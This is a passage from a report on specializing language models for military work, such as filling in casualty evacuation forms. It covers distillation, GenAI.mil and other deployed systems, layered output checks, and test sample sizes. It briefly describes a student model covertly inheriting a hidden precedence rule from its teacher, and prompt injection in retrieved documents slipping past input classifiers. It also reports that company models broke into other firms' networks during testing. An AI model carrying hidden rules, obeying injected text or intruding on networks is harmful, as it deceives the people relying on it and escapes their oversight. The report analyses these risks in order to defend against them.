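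*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find the effect when training changed all the weights. It also found the effect between models with different starting weights, sizes and architectures, which contradicts a strict version of the base-model condition. But transfer through number lists was much weaker between different models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control, and the typical rise among those students was 35.3 points. Between two different architectures, the figures were 14 percent and 2.5 points. When students learned from probabilities instead, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and models from the same source had no consistent advantage. Most of the detailed experiments used models with 160 million weights and simple preferences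 for animals.

For a military developer, the practical risk is that the student learns a hidden rule from its teacher, such as lowering the precedence code for messages containing a certain call sign. Reading the training forms might not reveal the rule. A student limited to fixed labels cannot express a liking for owls, but it could still follow such a rule. Choosing a teacher and student from different base models and training on labels instead of probabilities should reduce the risk, though neither eliminates it. Training on labels also gives up some of the information that makes distillation work.

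### What students lose, and the work of keeping them current

Average accuracy can hide a complete failure on rare cases. Suppose 10 of 10,000 training messages report chemical contamination. A student that always leaves line 9 blank is right 99.9 percent of the time and misses every contaminated site. The developer can have the teacher write more such messages, but also has to score the contamination reports separately.

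Distilled models have a related weakness with unfamiliar phrasing. In the experiment by Sander and colleagues, the distilled half-size model answered 65.7 percent of its training questions correctly but only 39.0 percent of new ones. The unpruned model showed no such gap. A student trained on tidy messages written by its teacher may do similarly badly on a frightened soldier's wording that the teacher would have understood.

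New equipment names cause trouble for the same reason. If soldiers call a new hoist by its brand name, a large model may work out the meaning from the rest of the message, or staff can explain the name in its prompt. A classifier has no prompt, so the developer has to retrain it or keep a list of names that an ordinary program replaces before the message reaches it.

Students also copy their teacher's mistakes, and Hsieh and colleagues warn that theirs inherit the teacher's biases. Random errors partly average out over thousands of examples, but the student learns a consistent one, such as reading "expectant" as pregnant. Measuring agreement with the teacher won't reveal such errors. If the teacher is right on 90 percent of messages and the student agrees with it on 97 percent, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 87 to 93 percent. Narrowing that range requires messages labeled by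 people.

Replacing one large model with many students multiplies the maintenance. The NVIDIA researchers suggest 10,000 to 100,000 examples per task as a rule of thumb, followed by periodic retraining on new data. At that rate, 20 students, one for each of 20 tasks, would need 200,000 to 2 million examples. Retraining each student twice a year would take 40 rounds of training and testing, and a revised form or a change of starting model can add more. Vehicles that are out of contact will keep running old versions, so each completed request should record which version of which student filled it in.

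## What is known from systems in military use

Armed forces began using language models before comparisons like these were available. The largest American platform, GenAI.mil, gives about three million people access to general-purpose models and leaves most of the narrowing to its users. Several smaller systems are narrowed further. Their developers have published a lot about adoption and speed but very little about errors.

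| System | Work it does | Narrowing that public documents describe | Public accuracy figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Office work on unclassified material | Instructions and documents that users supply | None |
| CamoGPT | Chat for Army users | Document sets chosen by units | None |
| EdgeRunner-Camo | Army questions, without a network | Fine-tuning on Army data | "Up to" 37% fewer errors on six tests, according to its maker |
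| WarClaw | Analysis and office work, without a network | Curated military training data; operator permission | None |
| LILT | Translation | Military vocabulary | None |
| ACME | Classifying sensitive information | Not disclosed | None; pilot announced in October 2026 |

### GenAI.mil and the counts of its users

The War Department opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025, with Google's Gemini for Government as its first product (War Department, 2025). OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government joined on 31 August 2026. By then over 1.7 million people had used the platform, according to Executive Gov, a trade news site. The newest figure is more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026).

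These counts don't all measure the same thing. On 12 June the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, spoke of 1.5 million people "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). Two weeks later, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office counted over 1.6 million people who had ever used GenAI.mil (CDAO, 2026). It is unlikely that nearly all of them used it daily. In May, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users. That averages 44 prompts per user in a little over five months, or about one every four days. Many of those users had joined recently, so regular users probably write far more, but the total probably also includes many who tried the platform a few times and stopped.

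Adoption is also weak evidence of quality, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to start using the platform on the day it opened.

### Secure hosting and user-built agents

Preparing a commercial model for GenAI.mil is mostly security work. According to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), the Defense Information Systems Agency builds a separate environment for the model while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. This protects the data but doesn't confine the model to a task. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) promises a custom version with safeguards "supporting all lawful uses", and the Department of War calls the product "tailored to warfighter needs". Neither announcement describes fine-tuning on military text.

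In ChatGPT Mil, users narrow the assistant themselves by setting up custom GPTs, which are copies of it with standing instructions and files. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) cites a person familiar with OpenAI's work as saying that staff can use the product for repeatable work such as filling in travel forms. A travel form is a good bounded task because its fields are known and a validator could check the dates and places against the traveler's orders. But standing instructions alone are a weak limit. In the test by Lei and colleagues, GPT-5 with only instructions answered more than a third of disguised out-of-scope requests.

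The platform supported more than 100,000 custom agents by mid-2026, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). The department has not published how many of them use a fixed output format or how many were tested before colleagues began relying on them.

OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they don't want models on this platform used for combat. OpenAI added that ChatGPT needs too much connectivity and computing power to be suitable for combat. Experience with GenAI.mil therefore provides evidence mostly about administrative writing, and little about a task like the evacuation request.

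### Answers grounded in web search

The War Department claimed that grounding Gemini's answers in Google Search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", but it gave no figures. Web grounding retrieves text from the open web, so nobody can list the permitted sources in advance. A soldier who asks how long a tourniquet can stay on might get an answer drawn from a civilian first-aid page, a reposted old manual, or a page that an enemy planted.

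A defense official quoted in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) made a similar complaint, saying that Gemini drew by default on what appeared to be cached web pages and calling this "catastrophic for accuracy in any context". The department's earlier tools, according to the official, used document sets that units had put together for their own purposes. Users could switch the web content off, but the official thought most wouldn't know the setting existed. The complaint comes from one anonymous person who preferred the older tools, and Google responded only by linking to a document on how it curates its index. Still, anyone can test the claim by asking the same doctrine questions with the setting on and off.

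Users can also upload documents to the platform, so a unit can get something close to vetted retrieval by uploading the current manual and switching off the web content. Users need training to do this, and accounts of the training differ. The department promised free sessions at launch, but a week later DefenseScoop's sources had seen no formal training. An article from Joint Base San Antonio mentions online lessons and a reminder in the tool to double-check everything it provides, though the reminder helps only when the user has something to check the answer against.

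Meanwhile, the department has closed narrower tools. On 26 June 2026 the CDAO shut down GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defense policy documents, and began moving its data into Gemini. Staff may find it easier to ask a question than to search, but the CDAO has not stated whether Gemini must answer policy questions from those documents alone. *Air Force Replaces Legacy AI Tools With GenAI.mil* (Collins, 2026) reported that the Air Force also shut down NIPRGPT, a chatbot built by its research laboratory, at the end of 2025. The Coast Guard still prefers its own tool, Ask Hamilton, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*.

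Early reviews were mixed. An infantry corporal drafted standard procedures for his company with Gemini and won praise for them, but he warned that users have to proofread everything. A reservist who used it for 60-day training plans found the results adequate but lacking doctrinal terms. One senior Army official rated Gemini among the best models the Army had received, while another defense official said people were "furious" that the platform did less than NIPRGPT. These accounts describe users' frustrations and the tools' main uses (awards, emails, performance reviews and orders), but they can't be used to estimate how often the answers are wrong, because users don't report errors they don't notice.

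### CamoGPT and a model tuned on Army data

CamoGPT is a chat system that the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center runs for soldiers. Aidan Doyle, a data engineer on the project, said in the U.S. Army's *ARMY INTELLIGENCE* that his team hosts published models from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral and doesn't train models itself. He wanted an Army-specific model because it would recognize Army acronyms better and base its recommendations on doctrine.

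On 18 August 2026 EdgeRunner AI and the center announced such a model, EdgeRunner-Camo, fine-tuned on Army data that includes material from CamoGPT. IC News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate* reports the company's claim that the model reduces error rates by up to 37 percent on six new Army tests. A 37 percent cut could be from 30 wrong answers in 100 to 19, or from 5 to 3, and the figure describes only the best of the six results. Results can vary between tests. FitzGerald and colleagues reported that the company's earlier model, EdgeRunner 20B, matched or beat GPT-5 in most comparisons but fell short on combat medicine at high reasoning effort. The announcement does not identify the comparison model or give the other five results, and leaves the details to a separate report.

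The use of CamoGPT data could matter more than the 37 percent. If the data includes questions that soldiers typed, the model has trained on something much closer to real use than exam questions. The data could also create a security problem, because a model's weights can retain traces of what it trained on. The company calls the model open-weight and also describes training environments for controlled unclassified information, but the announcement doesn't specify who may download the weights.

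The closest foreign equivalents provide no evidence from field use. SALUTE's Korean developers rule out using it in real operations, and the French team from Orange and Ouest-France built its model for a competition.

### WarClaw

EdgeRunner AI also sells WarClaw, an agent released in April 2026. It searches databases, interprets intelligence reports, collects information from the web, drafts briefings and works with Microsoft's office software. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* describes three differences from the better-known agents: its makers trained it on a curated military collection with help from former operators, it can run without an internet connection, and it needs the operator's permission to choose its own way of completing a task.

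None of this limits the work to a bounded task, since almost any staff job fits the description. The permission step is closer to a check on output, and works only if the operator can judge what the agent proposes. An operator who must approve dozens of steps an hour may stop reading them.

The article repeats a claim that agents built on well-known models reject military commanders' orders about 98 percent of the time, and attributes it to a paper co-written by EdgeRunner's founder, Tyler Saltsman. If that paper is the company's refusal study, the claim overstates the evidence. In that study, about 98 percent was the highest refusal rate for any model, and the prompts were veterans' questions, not orders.

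The company that makes WarClaw has agreements with the Army's special warfare school and Special Operations Command, and it is working with the Navy to put its software on submarines and warships. But the account of how well WarClaw works comes largely from Saltsman and includes no error rates.

### Translation and classification

Translation is a narrower task than anything on GenAI.mil, because each input has one expected kind of output. The American company LILT supplies a translation platform to the Army, Navy and Air Force. One user is the Western Hemisphere Institute for Security Cooperation, an Army school that teaches an 11-month staff course entirely in Spanish. According to LILT's press release on PR Newswire, translating the course material used to take a year but took a few weeks with the platform. Staff taught the system that "fires", which ordinary translation tools often mistranslate,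 is a warfighting function.

One officer called the system's results "100% accurate", but this is a testimonial, and nobody reports counting errors. Instructors who teach in Spanish may well notice a wrong term in class, but a unit translating captured documents from a language none of its members read would not have that check. Another officer praised the system because it "learns as it is used". Learning from use keeps the vocabulary current, but it also makes the system less predictable, so test results from January may not hold in June.

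The Pentagon plans to test AI on a task with much higher stakes, classifying sensitive information. In a memorandum of 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small-scale trial, within six months, of a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed, called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that, if the trial succeeds, ACME will become the single reference for all of the department's original classification decisions, which designated officials now make. The Pentagon did not immediately answer a question about which models the pilot would use.

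The final label in such a task comes from a short list, so a mask or a classifier could easily guarantee that the output is on the list. Choosing the right label is harder. An under-classified document can expose a plan to an enemy, while an over-classified one may not reach an ally who needs it. The department has a paper backlog of about 140 million pages, so a hypothetical error rate of 1 percent would mislabel 1.4 million of them. People make mistakes too, and an Air Force notice in August cited high error rates and frequent over-classification under the current process. The pilot could therefore compare the system with officials labeling the same documents, provided that experts separately determine the correct labels.

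Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, pointed out that an adversary can piece together sensitive information from several documents that each look harmless. A program that checks one document at a time can't detect this risk, even if it judges each document correctly.

### Official evaluations and incidents

The closest thing to an official evaluation is a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report published on 14 October 2026, which examined management, not accuracy. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan remained incomplete in April. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August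 2025. KJZZ reports that in the GAO's survey of ten AI projects, six officials had identified risks in operational use and four said their requirements did not align with the department's principles.

These findings are indirectly relevant to narrowing. If few people are available to define a system's permitted uses and monitor it afterwards, a well-narrowed system can end up operating outside its tested range without anyone noticing. But the survey didn't compare narrow systems with general ones, and most public reporting on it gives only its totals.

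No public incident report appears to describe a narrowed military language model failing in the field, or a general-purpose one failing because it had not been narrowed. Failures may be rare, units may not report them, or the reports may be classified. The incidents made public in 2026 happened during testing at the companies, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other firms' networks.

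### Purpose-built models against general ones

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization, is a leading critic of commercial models in military systems. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) addresses the use of these models in intelligence, surveillance and targeting. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, cites that work and sets out two objections. One is that nobody can stop personal information in a commercial model from contributing to targeting. The other is that organizations using such models for targeting have yet to show rigorous evidence that the models are safe and fit for the purpose. The Intercept (September 2026) reported that Khlaaf also doubted whether companies whose models had broken into other firms' networks should help the Pentagon design its safeguards.

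The best argument for purpose-built models follows from these objections. An armed force that chooses the training data knows who wrote it and can remove unwanted material. If it also limits the task, it can test the model on the cases that matter and keep it unchanged until the next test. Such a model can be small enough to work when an enemy cuts the network, a selling point that veteran-run startups gave Defense One (2026). Saltsman, who also sells an alternative to commercial systems, calls the training data of most of them a black box.

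The main argument for general models is speed. By the time a unit has collected data, trained a model and tested it, a newer general model may already do the task as well. Llama 3, with no Army-specific training, did slightly better on Army exam questions than the Army's own TRACLM-v3. The Pentagon's procurement strategy is "commercial-first", and its January 2026 AI strategy requires contracted models to be deployable within 30 days of public release, according to BISI's *Pentagon AI Integration and Anthropic*. General models also suit tasks that nobody planned for. Training a separate model for each of the 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil would be impractical, and many of those agents probably do work where a mistake would do little harm.

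Both arguments have gaps. Most military models described as purpose-built start from a commercial or open general-purpose model. EdgeRunner 20B began as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, so fine-tuning it on vetted data doesn't remove whatever personal information its weights hold from the original training. Fully meeting Khlaaf's objection would require training from scratch on vetted text, but there is far too little of it. The SALUTE team's filtered collection had 107 million tokens, while general-purpose models train on trillions.

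A newer model isn't necessarily better at a particular bounded task. GPT-5.4 nano, for example, did far worse than its predecessor on maths problems answered in XML. Each replacement therefore needs its own tests, and fast replacement leaves less time for them. The security work can also take far longer than 30 days. OpenAI announced its product for GenAI.mil in February 2026, and it went live at the end of August. Later versions may take less time now that the environment exists.

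The choice depends partly on whether a unit specializes the model itself or the system around it. A unit that changes models can keep its schemas, validators and approved document collections, but it has to repeat any fine-tuning. The Pentagon forced such a change in 2026 when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. Vincent reported that a federal judge ruled those actions "illegal and baseless" in late August. A unit that had built its own schema, document collection and test messages could have reused them with another vendor's model and measured any drop in performance.

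## What happens when the methods are combined, and how much testing a claim needs

No armed force appears to have published a design that combines all six methods, but the evacuation assistant shows how they would fit together. A small model, distilled from a larger one and fine-tuned on radio messages paired with correct forms, runs on a vehicle computer. Software retrieves the manual's current definitions of the codes, and a mask limits the output to the nine lines plus values for "not stated" and "not an evacuation request". The form then passes through a validator and a guard before the operator sends it.

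Suppose the soldier at the bridge adds "How long can this tourniquet stay on?" to the message about the two casualties. Each layer can prevent a different mistake.

| Layer | Mistake | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Training to decline | Answers the tourniquet question | The model has learned to refer treatment questions to a medic |
| Training to abstain | Enters "A" (US military) in line 8 | The model has learned to enter "not stated", and the program asks the sender |
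| Vetted retrieval | Uses an old manual's definition of "urgent" | The index holds only the current edition |
| Fine-tuning | Enters "A" for both patients in line 5, as if it meant "urgent" | Thousands of correct forms show that "A" means "ambulatory" in line 5 |
| Constrained decoding | Writes "smoke" in line 7 | The mask allows only code letters |
| Validator | Turns the grid's 7720 into 7270 | The program compares the digits with the message |
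| Guard | Enters "N" (no enemy) in line 6 | The guard compares the form with "haven't seen anybody since this morning" |

The mask and the validator stop their mistakes every time, while the trained layers stop theirs only at some measured rate.

One mistake could pass every layer. Suppose the leg wound needs surgery close to the front, so its code should be "B", but the model enters "A". The mask permits "A", and lines 3 and 5 both list two patients. The guard learned from similar text, so it also classifies heavy bleeding and a tourniquet as "urgent". The operator, who can't see the wound, sends the form. The helicopter arrives within the hour and takes the patient to a post without a surgeon.

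A stricter validator would not help with a wrong "A" in line 3. *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026), which pulled data from medical case reports, required the model to support each answer with a quotation from the source. That rule would make it harder to invent a nationality, because the message has no words about nationality to quote. But the rule checks only that the quoted words occur in the source, so the model could still quote "bleeding badly" to support the wrong "A".

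### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose the model gets 5 percent of forms wrong, the validator stops 60 percent of those, and the guard stops half of the rest. Of 10,000 forms, 500 are wrong. The validator stops 300 and the guard 100, which leaves 100 wrong forms, or 1 percent:

$$0.05 \times 0.40 \times 0.50 = 0.01$$

This assumes that the guard does as well on the errors the validator missed as on errors in general. Suppose testers tried the guard on all 500 wrong forms and it caught 250. Those 250 could all be among the 300 that the validator stops, in which case the guard adds nothing and 200 wrong forms, or 2 percent, get through. At the other extreme, the guard could catch all 200 that the validator missed. So with a guard that catches 50 percent of errors, the final error rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. To find the real figure, testers have to run the guard on the forms that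 the validator passed.

Some layers can't detect certain faults. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* illustrates this with invented success rates for prompt injection, which is text written to make a model disregard its instructions. When a user types the text, an input classifier and an output filter together reduce its success rate from 40 to 6 percent. When the text is in a retrieved document, the input classifier never receives it, and the same two layers reduce the rate only from 80 to 42 percent.

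Adding more checks of the same kind eventually stops helping. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, worked out why. Errors that survive one check are disproportionately the ones that would also fool the next. In a simplified version, a share $s$ of errors is invisible to every check, and each check misses a share $m$ of the others. If the model errs at rate $e$, then after $k$ checks

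$$\text{wrong forms released} = e\,[\,s + (1-s)\,m^k\,]$$

The table uses $e$ = 5 percent, $s$ = 20 percent and $m$ = 30 percent. A single check then misses 44 percent of errors on average. The middle column shows what a planner would predict by assuming that each further check also misses 44 percent of errors, independently of the other checks.

| Checks | Predicted if independent | With a shared blind spot |
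|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.97% | 1.36% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 1.01% |

Adding more checks can never bring the error rate below 1 percent here. In Han's own example with five checks, assuming that the checks fail independently understates failures 20-fold. His examples use synthetic data, so they don't show how large real models' blind spots are.

### Measurements of shared errors

Models trained on similar text with similar methods share blind spots, such as misreading "expectant". A misleading message can also fool two models that have nothing in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random.

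Voting does little to correct such errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

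Buying models from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. Each was 91 to 93 percent accurate, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. The correlation between their errors and those of small open models was only about 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time.

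Models are particularly poor at checking their own answers. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small models answered questions about medical images and then judged the answers. They accepted 71 percent of their own wrong answers. For each model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own as when it came from another model. Hiding the first answer and asking again helped little, because the models repeated the same or a compatible error 79 percent of the time. A guard fine-tuned from the same base model as the form-filler may have a milder version of this weakness, although the paper did not test such pairs.

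More encouragingly, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that three leading models shared only 16 to 21 percent of their errors when checking long pieces of work against a list of requirements. Many of those errors came from how strictly each model read a requirement, and strictness varies more between models than factual knowledge does.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing produced by one model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7 percent of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by another company's model raised the figure to 56.7 percent. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may reflect that model's ability rather than its independence. Song also excluded one batch of same-model reviews because he could not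 confirm where the text came from.

The information a guard receives may matter more than who built it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), the worst judge that could read the source document scored 0.775, while the best judge that couldn't scored 0.587 (guessing scores 0.5). For the evacuation assistant's guard, a recording of the radio message would be better than a transcript, because a guard that reads the same faulty transcript as the model can't detect the transcription error.

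### Experiments that switch layers on and off

Few studies test a whole system with and without each layer, and none of the following is military:

- *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) combined a fine-tuned 8-billion-weight model, which extracted values from notes, with fixed-rule calculators. Removing the description of the fields and the worked examples from the prompt lowered accuracy from 86.7 to 79.2 percent. Because the test removed both together, it can't show which mattered more.
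- *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values* (2026) extracted measurements from heart reports with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. A rule-based text search changed little. Constrained decoding secured the required format but lowered the other scores.
- *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) added guards to a research assistant one stage at a time. The share of unsafe requests it defended against rose from 32.4 percent to 45.1 with a guard on the input, 48.4 with another on the plan, and 53.7 with all of them. Most of the gain came from the first guard, and nearly half of the unsafe requests still succeeded.

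These numbers depend on how the researchers remove a layer. When testers remove the guard from the evacuation assistant, the forms it would have flagged can go straight to the aircrew or to a person. The guard looks valuable if the forms go to the aircrew, but it can look useless if they go to a person. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) found that choosing between two such options changed one layer's measured contribution 56-fold. Researchers had stated what happened to a removed layer's inputs for only one of the 19 layered defenses it examined.

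### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose a system fails on a share $p$ of messages. The chance that it passes $n$ independent tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still give a clean run 5 percent of the time is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A claim that the assistant gets at most 0.1 percent of forms wrong therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure.

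| Claimed failure rate | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 474 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,740 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,400 |

A system that meets the claimed error rate can still fail this test. If the assistant gets 0.05 percent of forms wrong, half the claimed rate, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 forms without an error. A developer should therefore plan for more tests than the minimum and fix the number in advance, because testing until the result looks good would invalidate the bound.

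When testing finds failures, whether a system qualifies still depends on the upper bound of the failure rate. In an invented example from *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), testers estimate a serious failure rate of 1.8 percent, below the limit of 2.5 percent, but the system does not qualify because the upper bound is 2.9 percent. Thresholds should also be set with an allowance for chance. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examined thresholds that developers would choose from the observed error rate alone, and in 147 of 190 cases the error rate exceeded the promised level too often.

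Testers also have to define failure carefully. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports 604 cases in which models wrote engineering descriptions in a formal language, all of which eventually passed the format check. This supports a format failure rate below about 0.5 percent for the four models and the kinds of request tested, but a correctly formatted description that was wrong would still count as a success.

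### Drawing test messages as they arrive in use

The 3/n rule holds only if the test messages are independent draws from the traffic the system will handle. Suppose the assistant gets 0.02 percent of forms wrong on clear radio links and 3 percent on noisy ones. If testers use 3,000 messages from exercises with clear links, they have a 55 percent chance of seeing no failures, and the rule would then give an upper bound of 0.1 percent. If one message in ten arrives over a noisy link in the field, the real failure rate is 0.32 percent, more than three times that bound. Rewording 100 messages 30 times each wouldn't give 3,000 independent tests either, because a model that misreads one version will probably misread many of the others.

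Existing test cases often don't match the conditions of use, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out. If messages in use are noisier, for example, a developer can give noisy test messages more weight, but only if the test set contains some. Reweighting can't account for deliberate attacks by an enemy. Testing for those requires people who try to attack the system, and their results can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

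Narrowing a model to one task makes it easier to test on a representative sample. Nobody can list everything three million users might ask a general assistant. Evacuation requests, however, have a known purpose, known senders and a stock of past messages, so testers can draw a sample and check that it includes night operations, allied accents and bad links. They can also test rare cases separately. If one message in 1,000 reports contamination, a random sample of 3,000 contains only about three such messages, but testers need 300 to support a claim of at most 1 percent errors on contamination reports.

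Fixed rules reduce the number of tests further. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) shows that if analysis settles some of the inputs, testers need to sample only the rest. Suppose 80 percent of requests arrive through a menu, and an ordinary program that engineers have proved correct converts them. The model then handles only the other 20 percent, and it can fail on 0.5 percent of those while the overall failure rate stays within the claimed 0.1 percent. Supporting the claim then takes 600 tests without a failure instead of 3,000.

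### Retesting after a change

A test result belongs to one combination of weights, documents, schema and thresholds.

| Change | What may differ | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, including compression | Any answer, and every confidence score | The whole system, with new thresholds |
| Documents | Answers from the new edition, and search rankings for other questions | Questions about the changed passages, and a sample of the rest |
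| Schema | Field order, and the choices the mask leaves open | All forms, comparing contents as well as format |
| Threshold | Which forms go to a person | Usually only a recount of saved scores |

Retesting can take less work than the first test. If reviewers have already confirmed the correct forms for 3,000 messages, a program can run the new version on the same messages and send reviewers only the forms that changed. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) develops a statistical version of this comparison, in which people label chosen prompts until there is enough evidence that the update is better, worse or the same within a set margin. But developers who adjust a system after every run gradually fit it to the stored messages, so each test must include some new ones.

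### What official guidance asks for

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible for many AI components", partly because small changes in the input can alter the output. Frequent configuration changes also make it harder to generalize from any one test. The guidebook treats software that follows human-written rules as ordinary software, for which standard test methods work. On that view, standard methods are enough for the mask and the validator, but the model and the guard are harder to test. The guidebook leaves problems specific to generative AI, which includes language models, to later releases.

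Other American guidance covers generative systems directly but more generally. The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) calls for testing in a controlled environment to address variation in outputs, and notes that these tools may need system-level guardrails. In December 2024 the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) released a toolkit of assessments for generative AI projects, described in its *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024).

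In Britain, the MOD's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) sets binding rules for all defence projects that include AI, but describes itself as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Implementing dependable AI in defence*, the rules require developers to demonstrate performance at boundary conditions and on realistic edge cases, and to monitor it continuously in use. Under its revised AI strategy, NATO plans a shared approach to testing across the Alliance, using a network of test centres.
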